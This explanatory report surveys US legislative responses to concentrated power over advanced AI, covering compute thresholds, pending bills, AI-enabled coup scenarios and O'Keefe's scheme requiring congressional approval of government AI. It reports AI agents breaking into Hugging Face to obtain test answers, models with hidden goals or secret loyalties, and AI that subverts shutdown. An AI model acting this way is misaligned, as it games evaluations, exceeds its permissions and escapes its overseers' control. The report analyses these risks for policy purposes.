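# How legislatures have dealt with concentrated power over advanced AI

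## What is concentrated power over advanced AI, and what can a legislature do about it?

Power over advanced AI is concentrated when a few people or organizations can decide how developers build it and who uses it for what, while everyone else has little ability to check them. Those few could be a president and some trusted officials, or the heads of a handful of companies. Legislatures have a role because they write the laws that govern both groups and are responsible for overseeing the rest of government. In the United States, members of Congress wrote a series of bills in 2025 and 2026 on who should control the strongest AI systems, but Congress has enacted very little of what they proposed.

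### What the words mean

"Advanced AI" is a loose phrase for general-purpose AI systems near the limit of what developers can currently make. Legislators need a measurable definition, and several bills in Congress use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, covers systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need just under four months to do that many, so in practice the threshold applies to developers with very large data centres.

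A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, uses the same 10²⁶ figure and counts later rounds of training towards it. The bill's duties also grow with a developer's size, which it measures financially. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years; for a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

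Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because the relation between them keeps changing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very fast AI progress would require of institutions, estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. It also estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match this year's 10²⁶-operation model next year with a third of the operations, which would keep it under a 10²⁶ threshold.

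So it matters who can change which AI systems a law covers. Under the U.S. Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official could therefore release developers from the law but could not extend it to a smaller model that turned out to be just as dangerous.

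Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, though the bills differ on the details. Hawley and Blumenthal define it as AI that can work on its own for long stretches towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and could modify itself in ways that get around human control.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have proposed banning superintelligence outright. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September 2026, defined superintelligence to include any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the definition covered AI that "exceeds" human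 performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. Some models already on sale arguably match people at a broad range of tasks, so the first wording might have banned them.

The White House uses the term differently again. President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. The order applies to documents across the executive branch, except statutes. A federal memo about super intelligence may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot.

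### Two fears, and why they conflict

Some legislators fear that the president and the executive departments will gain unchecked power through AI, because machines could do work that now requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. Others fear the companies. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the risk of human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence", which could be either the executive or a company.

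A remedy for either fear tends to make the other worse. A regulator strong enough to restrain the largest AI companies has powers that a president could misuse. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development or use of a frontier model, even inside the company, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the president can fire the Secretary, a president would have a new way to punish a company or help a favoured rival.

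The sponsors limited that power. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The company can demand a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives a copy of every order, and no other federal official may restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. These are real constraints, but 45 days is a long time in this industry, and the Secretary may sometimes act without advance notice.

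They also restrict only what the government does to companies. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the bill offers little to a legislator who worries mainly about how a president might use AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the executive branch more power over advanced AI. Developers would have to give the Secretary of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computers can run the model without asking its developer. The bill would also require the Secretary to draw up options for what to do if superintelligence seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Nationalization would end private control of the strongest models by putting them under the president.

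If a legislature instead leaves the companies alone, they are free to refuse the state. A developer might, for example, decline to let the government use its model for mass surveillance. Many people would welcome that refusal, and it would be a check on the executive. But unelected managers whom voters cannot remove would be deciding a public question, and they could also refuse something the public badly needs.

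An AI regulator might also do much more under one president than under another. Sanders and Casar's bill would create a cabinet-level department to review models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The department's head would work for the president. When they introduced the bill, the president had just told the United Nations, in remarks that Common Dreams quoted, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

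### Loss of control is a different problem

Loss of control means that the AI system escapes human direction. Concentrated power is a concern about the person giving the system instructions, and it can arise even when the system works perfectly.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by cause. They separate deliberate misuse by people from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They place concentration of power under systemic risks, which do not require any AI system to behave badly. They add that most real cases will mix the categories. Still, if engineers made every model perfectly obedient, loss of control would largely go away, but whoever commanded the best model would be more powerful than before.

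Legislators often mention concentrated power and loss of control together. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". The bills mostly deal with loss of control. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lists seven kinds of behaviour under "loss-of-control scenario", from subverting a shutdown mechanism to acting contrary to programming. Read literally, the latter covers many ordinary software bugs. The bill separately lists erosion of civil liberties and of economic competition as one kind of "adverse AI incident", which is about the closest it comes to addressing concentrated power.

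Recent events explain some of this emphasis. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, according to a Washington Post account that Common Dreams quoted. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists several proposals that followed. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from that July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their advanced systems.

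Bills about rogue AI also affect who has power over AI. A kill switch, for example, addresses loss of control, but someone must decide when to use it. That decision stays with the company if the developer holds the switch, and goes to the executive branch if an official does.

### What a legislature can do

Congress has six main tools. They bind different people, and most of them have an obvious gap.

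| Tool | How it binds | Where it runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Companies and agencies must obey it, and courts enforce it. | Both chambers must agree, and the president can veto. |
| Spending | Agencies may spend only what Congress appropriates, and Congress can forbid a particular use of the money. | It has little hold on a company that spends its own money. |
| Confirmation of officials | A nominee for a senior post needs a majority in the Senate. | The House has no vote, and some posts do not require confirmation. |
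| Hearings and subpoenas | A subpoena compels a witness to testify or hand over documents, on pain of contempt. | The majority party usually controls subpoenas, and enforcing one can take years. |
| Required reports | A statute orders an agency or a company to tell Congress certain things on a schedule. | Congress learns something, and must then act by other means. |
| Amendments to must-pass bills | The measure becomes law together with a bill that few members dare to block. | Negotiators from the two chambers can take it out again. |

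The usual vehicle for such amendments is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law.

Oversight includes hearings, document requests, subpoenas and required reports, but it cannot always compel an answer. After the Hugging Face break-in, Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Common Dreams reported that he later complained the companies had left most of his questions unanswered. There is no penalty for ignoring a letter, and Casar's party was in the minority and could not issue subpoenas on its own. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Hawley, a member of the majority, opened an investigation of OpenAI that September. Even in an investigation, no one has to answer without a subpoena. If a federal official defies one, criminal contempt depends on prosecutors who work for the president.

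A legislature can also give up a tool through the details of a bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary would write the rules for the largest AI developers. The Senate confirms most under secretaries, but the U.S. House of Representatives text has the Secretary of Commerce appoint this one, with no mention of a Senate vote.

### From a draft to a law

News reports call a text "legislation" at every stage, including before anyone has introduced it as a bill. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, a text that legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. The first page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is labeled "discussion draft" and has blanks for the bill number and statement of purpose. It also includes the words "introduced the following bill", although the legislators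 had not yet introduced it.

Part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). When a bill is introduced, it gets a number, starting with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate, and goes to one or more committees. Most bills get no further. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees the day it was introduced. In September the page listed no later action.

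A bill number is the quickest way to tell an introduced bill from an announced one. Common Dreams wrote in early September that Sanders and Casar had "introduced" their ban, but in the middle of the month WLRN still listed it among bills that had not been formally introduced. The two unveiled the bill on 23 September, when the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass. Landes' *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, on the news aggregator NewsBreak, lists the numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and reports that both bills were still in committee after the November elections.

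A committee that wants to advance a bill holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, any senator can keep debate open on most bills, a tactic called the filibuster, and ending debate takes 60 votes out of 100. A party with 52 or 53 seats therefore usually needs votes from the other party. Nominations and certain budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote requirement.

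Both chambers must pass identical text, which then goes to the president to sign or veto. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. A bill that would take power from the president therefore normally needs either the president's consent or those two-thirds majorities.

Bills also expire at the end of each two-year Congress. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors of any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

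A federal law can also override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, but would leave general laws and rules on the use of AI in place. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois statutes that this clause targets. Preemption removes a state check on the companies, and whether anything replaces it depends on how strong the federal rules are and how willing the executive is to enforce them.

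## How could advanced AI weaken the checks on a government, and what could a legislature require?

Congress relies on the executive branch to carry out its laws, and a president relies on about two million civilian employees and more than a million soldiers to carry out orders. Any of them can refuse an order, delay it, or tell a journalist or a member of Congress about it. The checks and balances listed in the Constitution depend on this unlisted one, because judges can stop only actions that somebody has noticed, and congressional committees need witnesses.

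Officials also have personal reasons to resist illegal orders. The law scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, and that those who go along may face prosecution under a later president. They list scandals that came out because an employee or officer spoke up, including the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib.

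In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but enough legislators got into the building to vote the decree down within hours. Several commanders had refused orders, which probably prevented something much worse, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an agenda from Forethought, a research organization that works on preparing for very capable AI. If the president had instead sent machines that obeyed every order, the legislators might never have held the vote.

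### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group or even one person could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Its definition of a coup includes both a military takeover and a head of state removing every limit on the office, one by one. Both used to require many willing helpers.

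An AI workforce could be loyal to one person. When a department replaces staff with AI systems, someone has to decide whose instructions the systems follow, and what they do when an instruction conflicts with the law. Forethought does not expect these systems to obey a leader blindly by default, since many people will press for military and government systems that respect the law. But a head of state has real authority over the armed forces and can reasonably argue that military AI should obey its commander-in-chief. In one Forethought scenario, the armed forces buy robots during an international crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

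Automation could increase a government's power well before anyone attempts a coup. Most governments have legal powers that they use sparingly because investigating and prosecuting people takes staff. With cheap AI labor, a leader could use those powers fully, and mainly against opponents, and each case might still be lawful.

Someone could also give an AI system a loyalty that its owner does not know about. Forethought thinks the person most likely to do this is the head of an AI company that has automated most of its own research. The head could tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. An army might later buy equipment designed by those systems and fail to detect the loyalty, even with careful testing.

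Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In April 2025, Forethought judged that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that building it into a major model unnoticed would be very difficult. It expects both hiding and detection to improve, but does not claim to know which will improve faster. Timing makes this problem awkward for a legislature, because procurement law lets an agency inspect what it buys, but the tampering might have happened years earlier inside a private company.

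Even a government that still employed people would be vulnerable if a few of those people had much better AI than everyone else. Companies already use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. As models become more dangerous, companies and governments will restrict access further, but a chief executive or a president may be able to demand an exemption. Today a company needs many researchers with access to its best models, but if AI takes over the research, a handful of executives could be the only people who know what the company has. According to Forethought's policy agenda, an executive order already gives parts of the U.S. government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. That lead is short, and the government has sensible reasons to want it, but it would matter more if AI progress became much faster.

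### Would winning a race to superintelligence protect democracy?

The usual argument for building superintelligence quickly is that China might otherwise build it first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund an effort like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that even if the United States won such a race, it could lose its separation of powers.

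Advocates of racing to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. But a company, a project leader or some part of the national security establishment would operate the system, not the United States as a whole. If the system could overpower China, it could presumably also overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the American armed forces. Democracy would then survive only if the few people in control wanted it to. A race makes this harder to avoid because developers work fast and in secret, which leaves little time to settle who should give the orders.

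Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage for the sake of argument. They think it would require a very sudden jump in military capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI improves gradually, other countries can keep up, which weakens both the case for racing and this danger.

Power over other countries also does not necessarily give a government unchecked power at home. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and its separation of powers survived. In 1946, Congress passed a law that put atomic energy under civilian instead of military control. But a superintelligent system with robots might be able to read mail, run a ministry and arrest a senator, none of which an atomic bomb can do. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore depends at least as much on the range of tasks the technology can do as on the military advantage it gives.

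### How much of this is a forecast?

Forethought's report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Forethought said in 2025 that every danger the report describes required AI much more advanced than what existed. It added that loyal AI workforces and hidden loyalties in AI systems matter mainly once governments and armies use AI in important roles.

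Some of the conditions that would let AI weaken the checks on a government have since come closer to being met. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI systems can carry out a serious cyberattack. The American military uses AI heavily to select targets. An article in Just Security cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that a version of the chatbot Grok contributed to work behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* cites the head of U.S. Central Command as saying that human operators remain responsible for decisions on the use of force.

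The civilian bureaucracy has changed much less. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch, which is slow to adopt software. But they think existing systems could already support more surveillance, automated law enforcement and mass persuasion. A legislator could therefore reasonably worry about selective prosecution now and prepare for the possibility of a robot army.

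The other checks on a president would also remain. Courts still restrain the executive, as when a federal judge granted the AI company Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026. But courts may have trouble with AI, because machines can act faster than a judge can issue an order and it may be hard to prove which agency was behind an action online. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that standards of judicial review also assume human officials who can explain their actions. According to Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected an early due-process challenge to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, while acknowledging that its workings were opaque.

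Elections also still work. In November 2026, voters took both chambers of Congress away from the president's party, in elections run by state and local officials, who do not work for the president. Forethought worries that a leader with exclusive access to superhuman political strategy could keep winning elections. That may be right, but campaigns are competitive, so the advantage would shrink a lot if the opposition had similar tools.

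Rivalry between agencies is a harder check to judge. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so it helps if the army, the police and the intelligence services do not all depend on the same AI. Using different suppliers helps less if they all used one company's AI to design their products. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* warns that AI seems to weaken both leaks and tensions between agencies as checks on the national security bureaucracy.

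AI could also make a government easier to supervise. Forethought's policy agenda notes that AI systems create records as they work and often write out their reasoning, and that other AI systems can read all of it. No inspector general has ever had a comparable record of every official's reasoning. These records would help with supervision only if someone outside the executive could see them.

The human check also has drawbacks. Officials who stall may be resisting an illegal order, or they may just dislike the policy that voters chose. O'Keefe and colleagues disagree among themselves about how much AI the government should use, and they accept that letting a president carry out an agenda efficiently has democratic advantages. Forethought takes seriously the objection that safeguards slow the adoption of AI, since a democracy must also survive foreign competition.

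### Why not give everyone the same AI?

Sharing advanced AI widely could keep a few people from having much better AI than everyone else, but some capabilities are dangerous in anyone's hands. A model that helps a legislature find security holes in government computer systems could also help a criminal find them. Denying a capability to everyone also works badly if insiders can get around the restriction, because one person may still end up with it.

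Forethought recommends different rules for access to different AI capabilities. It would share help with strategy and general intellectual work widely, so that the opposition can plan as well as the government can. Hacking tools would go first to the people who defend important systems. Employees and outside auditors would have access to AI that does AI research, because they need it to catch hidden loyalties in AI systems. Military capabilities would stay restricted, and several public bodies would supervise them. Where secrecy is unavoidable, Forethought recommends informing legislators from all the major parties, because if only the majority's leaders knew, the secret might stay within the president's own party.

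For the same reason, Forethought recommends against merging frontier AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project could have better security and less reason to cut corners. But nobody outside it would know enough to check its work, and every agency would depend on its models. The nationalization option in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would create this problem. In case a crisis leads to a government project anyway, Forethought suggests having a template ready that includes a governing board drawn from several institutions, outside audits and an expiry date.

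### Rules for the government's own AI

Forethought's policy agenda recommends that legislatures regulate how governments buy and use AI, starting with the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement. In the United States, it recommends doing this through the annual defense and intelligence bills. AI companies cannot regulate government use in Congress's place, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how officials use their models.

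The main American rules on autonomous weapons, for example, are in a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. Several bills would write human control into law. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a designated human commander ultimate authority over AI-enabled weapons, and Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would forbid autonomous systems from killing without human authorization. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a similar House bill, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act includes language on human judgment.

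These proposals mostly address machines that decide to kill on their own, and do less about one person commanding too many machines. If one officer directs a thousand drones, a human is in charge, but the soldiers who might have refused the order are gone. Forethought would limit how much autonomous force any one person can command, and suggests requiring several people to approve some uses. It also raises geofencing, which restricts where a weapon can operate, as a way to make these systems harder to use against domestic opponents.

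The Stimson Center proposes a civilian version of human control, in which Congress would define life-altering decisions and require an identifiable official to review any that AI makes and give written reasons. Agencies would also have to publish inventories of the AI they use in decisions and explain how people can appeal. This would help someone who has lost a benefit find out why. It would help less if the official had to approve hundreds of recommendations a day and got into trouble for being slow.

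A more ambitious idea is to build the refusal into the AI system itself. In 2025 the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organization, held a workshop on "law-following AI". The term refers both to AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal methods, and to the proposal that the law should require this design in some settings. A government system designed this way would provide part of the check that conscientious officials now provide when they refuse illegal orders.

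Someone still has to decide which orders are illegal, and inside the executive branch that is often the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose head the president appoints. If the AI accepts the office's opinions as law, a president can get an order carried out by first obtaining a favourable opinion. If the AI judges legality itself, it will sometimes overrule an elected president, and it will sometimes be wrong. Congress could list statutes that the system must always obey, or specify that a court order outranks an opinion from the president's lawyers. Those rules would settle many cases, though probably not a constitutional crisis in which each side claims that the law supports it.

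Some dangerous acts may also be legal. Forethought's example is building a secret loyalty into a model, which might break no existing law. Congress could close that gap fairly easily by making building one a crime.

A legislature also needs ways to find out when officials break the rules. Forethought would require agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Suspicious behaviour would trigger an automatic alert to a court or a congressional committee, and whistleblowers in secret programmes would have clearer rights to talk to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security.

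### Asking Congress before using AI

Cullen O'Keefe (2026) says in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that rules like these are necessary but will always have gaps, which a capable AI system would be good at finding. He proposes that the executive branch get Congress's approval for each AI system it wants to use in the areas most open to abuse. O'Keefe is research director at the Institute for Law and AI and used to work on policy and legal questions at OpenAI.

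He compares this with the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate does not vet every clerk, because that would take all its time and a single clerk can do only limited damage. But if a few AI systems do the work of a whole department, choosing those systems matters about as much as choosing the department's head. Judging a particular system is also easier than writing rules in advance for all possible systems. Senators can decide that a nominee has poor judgment without a legal definition of good judgment, and members of Congress could assess an AI system similarly.

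Congress would first pass a law listing "Protected Use Cases", in which the government may not use AI without specific permission. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments as candidates. Many agencies would be unaffected. The Posse Comitatus Act set a precedent by forbidding the use of regular military forces for domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it.

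Suppose the FBI wants AI to run criminal investigations. O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines information the government has lawfully collected, such as purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. An unscrupulous government could also use it to investigate opponents and not allies, and defendants can rarely prove that kind of bias in court.

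The process would go roughly like this:

1. Using the system is illegal by default. Employees who willfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, and so do companies that willfully help them. The law exempts narrow AI tools, which might include a program that only matches fingerprints.
2. The FBI may still build and test a prototype, with generous funding from Congress so that companies will take part despite the risk of a rejection. It briefs the relevant committees along the way and asks which tests they want to see.
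3. The president sends Congress a detailed request. It describes the models, the safeguards, the test results, who may use the system and for what, and which later changes the FBI would be allowed to make.
4. Congress negotiates and amends. It might require regular reports, limit the system to one type of crime, or let the permission expire after two years.
5. Both chambers vote on a bill that permits this particular system. It takes effect when the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto.

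Afterwards, the FBI can run the system it described. If the law covers only criminal investigations, the FBI cannot use the system for domestic intelligence. It also cannot change the system in ways the law does not allow. Prosecutors who want their own AI must make a separate request, and every other system in a protected area is still illegal.

A law would need to define carefully where testing ends and use begins, because an agency could call a system a prototype for years while running it on real suspects. O'Keefe recognizes this danger but considers it manageable. A sensible first step might be to forbid agencies to open a case or seek a warrant based on test results.

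Congress would need people who can evaluate what the FBI sends it. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and the minority, plus some shared nonpartisan staff. The minority would have its own experts to consult even when the majority had no interest in asking questions. The office would have employees with security clearances and secure computers for classified systems.

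### What if the president's party controls Congress?

A Congress friendly to the president would probably approve more than it should. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that party loyalty drives Congress more than any wish to defend its powers. The scheme would still make things harder for a president, mainly because of what happens when Congress does nothing.

Most oversight laws let the executive go ahead unless Congress objects. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill on military AI would require senior defense officials to approve high-consequence uses and would require that Congress be notified, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. To stop a use it objected to, Congress would have to pass a law, probably over the president's veto.

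Congress used to be able to cancel executive decisions more easily, because many statutes let one chamber do it alone. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case that arose after the House overturned the attorney general's decision to let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change the legal rights of people outside the legislature only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

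O'Keefe's scheme fits that rule because every approval is an ordinary law. Despite the name "advice and consent", the Senate could not approve a system on its own, as it does a nominee. The table shows the difference the default makes, assuming every member votes and the Senate keeps its 60-vote rule.

| Design | What the president needs to go ahead | What opponents need to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
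| Notice to Congress | Sign-off from officials and a notification | A new law, usually over a veto: 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| Congress may disapprove | Nothing further, if Congress does not act | A joint resolution, usually over a veto: the same 290 and 67 |
| One chamber may cancel | Not available since *Chadha* | Not available since *Chadha* |
| Default ban with approval by law | A House majority and 60 senators | A majority in the House, or 41 senators |

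A president whose party had 53 Senate seats would therefore need seven votes from the other party for each new system. That is a substantial check even under one-party government, but it lasts only as long as the filibuster does. The Senate's majority can change the rule, as it has done for nominations. The president's allies could also put a sweeping permission into the annual defense bill, so that the minority would have to block the whole bill to stop it. The original statute could not prevent this, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

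The 60-vote threshold also makes the strongest objection to the scheme more serious, because a determined minority could keep useful AI out of law enforcement for years for reasons unrelated to the system in question. O'Keefe concedes that gridlock and polarization are reasonable concerns, but he thinks automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. Congress could reduce this problem by keeping the list of protected uses short and approving low-risk systems in advance.

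O'Keefe suggests that an agency's permission might lapse entirely if the agency breaks one of the conditions. Congress can write that into the law, but under *Chadha* it cannot let a committee make the binding decision on whether the agency broke the condition. A court or an executive official would have to decide that. *Chadha* also bars the law from requiring a committee's approval for later changes to the system, so Congress would have to describe the permitted changes in advance or pass another bill.

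Enforcement would be weaker than the penalties suggest, because federal prosecutors answer to the president, who can also pardon offenders. But the companies that supply the models might be more cautious than the officials, since the next president's prosecutors could also charge them. Their caution would matter because the FBI would find it hard to run a frontier model without a supplier.

Getting the ban enacted may be the hardest part. A Congress led by the president's opponents, as the new one in January 2027 will be, will like the idea, but the president can veto it. A Congress led by the president's allies has little reason to pass it. Having the ban start after the next presidential election might help, because neither party would know when voting whose president it will restrain. Forethought makes a related argument that even powerful leaders have reason to support protections against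 coups while they do not know who will be in a position to seize power.

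## Which legislators have raised the question, and in what terms?

Members of Congress from both parties have asked who should control advanced AI, but their fears often differ. Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Elizabeth Warren worry about large technology companies, while Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar object to the billionaires behind them. At the House's main hearing on the subject in 2025, most members focused on China. Legislators have said much less about what an American president might do with advanced AI.

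### Hawley and Blumenthal on the technology companies

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee took up the question on 25 July 2023, when Blumenthal was its chair and Hawley its senior Republican. In the transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Hawley describes a dystopia where at most three corporations control AI and act as "governments unto themselves". He then adds that the United States government or foreign entities might also control it.

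Later in the hearing, Hawley asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, how much of the company Google owned. Amodei agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 percent were broadly correct. He said Google had no board seats and that the relationship was mostly about computer hardware. Hawley noted that Microsoft reportedly owned almost 49 percent of OpenAI. He also asked whether Google planned to build Anthropic's model, Claude, into its search engine, where it could hold people's attention and sell them things. Amodei said this was not happening at the time and that he could not speak to the future.

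Amodei also explained that Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, such as not producing misinformation. Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology, since Google might think it perfectly ethical to keep people scrolling for as long as possible. Hawley had asked about ownership, and Amodei had answered by describing how the model behaves. Hawley had a point, because somebody still chooses the principles even if a model follows them perfectly.

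Blumenthal wanted a new agency to license companies that do high-risk AI development, but he said that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate. He therefore also wanted a private right of action, which would let people sue a company themselves even if the industry had captured the agency or a president had told it to ignore violations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that any agency could match the industry's resources. He estimated that investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into start-ups working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in every relevant respect.

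The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio came closest of the witnesses to describing abuse by a government. He wanted several allied countries to work on defenses against rogue AI, partly in case one of their governments "isn't democratic anymore". He said a formerly democratic country with power over a superhuman AI should not be the only one working on the problem. When Blumenthal returned to the idea, Bengio suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Blumenthal then talked about how an American regulator could cooperate with the others, but did not ask what would happen if the United States stopped being democratic.

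Hawley ended his first round of questions by calling control by "just a handful of companies and governments" a huge problem. His later legislation fits his concern about companies better than his concern about governments. The bill he and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have the Secretary of Energy consider nationalization, which would give the strongest models to the federal government.

### Control by China

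On 25 June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, asked whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead the future of AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would try to "surveil and suppress us at every turn". He also played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe.

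Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, argued that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower and set the rules for everyone else. He wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether the comparison was right. Clark said it was partly wrong, because private companies had built frontier AI, but that the country should keep the necessary energy and computing power at home. Torres did not ask who within the United States would command the superintelligence, the question with which Katzke and Futerman begin their objection to racing.

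Clark believed that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so authoritarian countries would produce AI with authoritarian values, whatever the builders personally wanted, and democracies would produce better technology. That may be true of what a chatbot will say about Tiananmen Square, but it is less reassuring about who controls how the AI is used, because a government could use the same American model to investigate a fraud or to harass its opponents. Clark also urged federal agencies, particularly intelligence agencies, to adopt AI faster. No member asked how Congress would supervise the agencies once they had done so.

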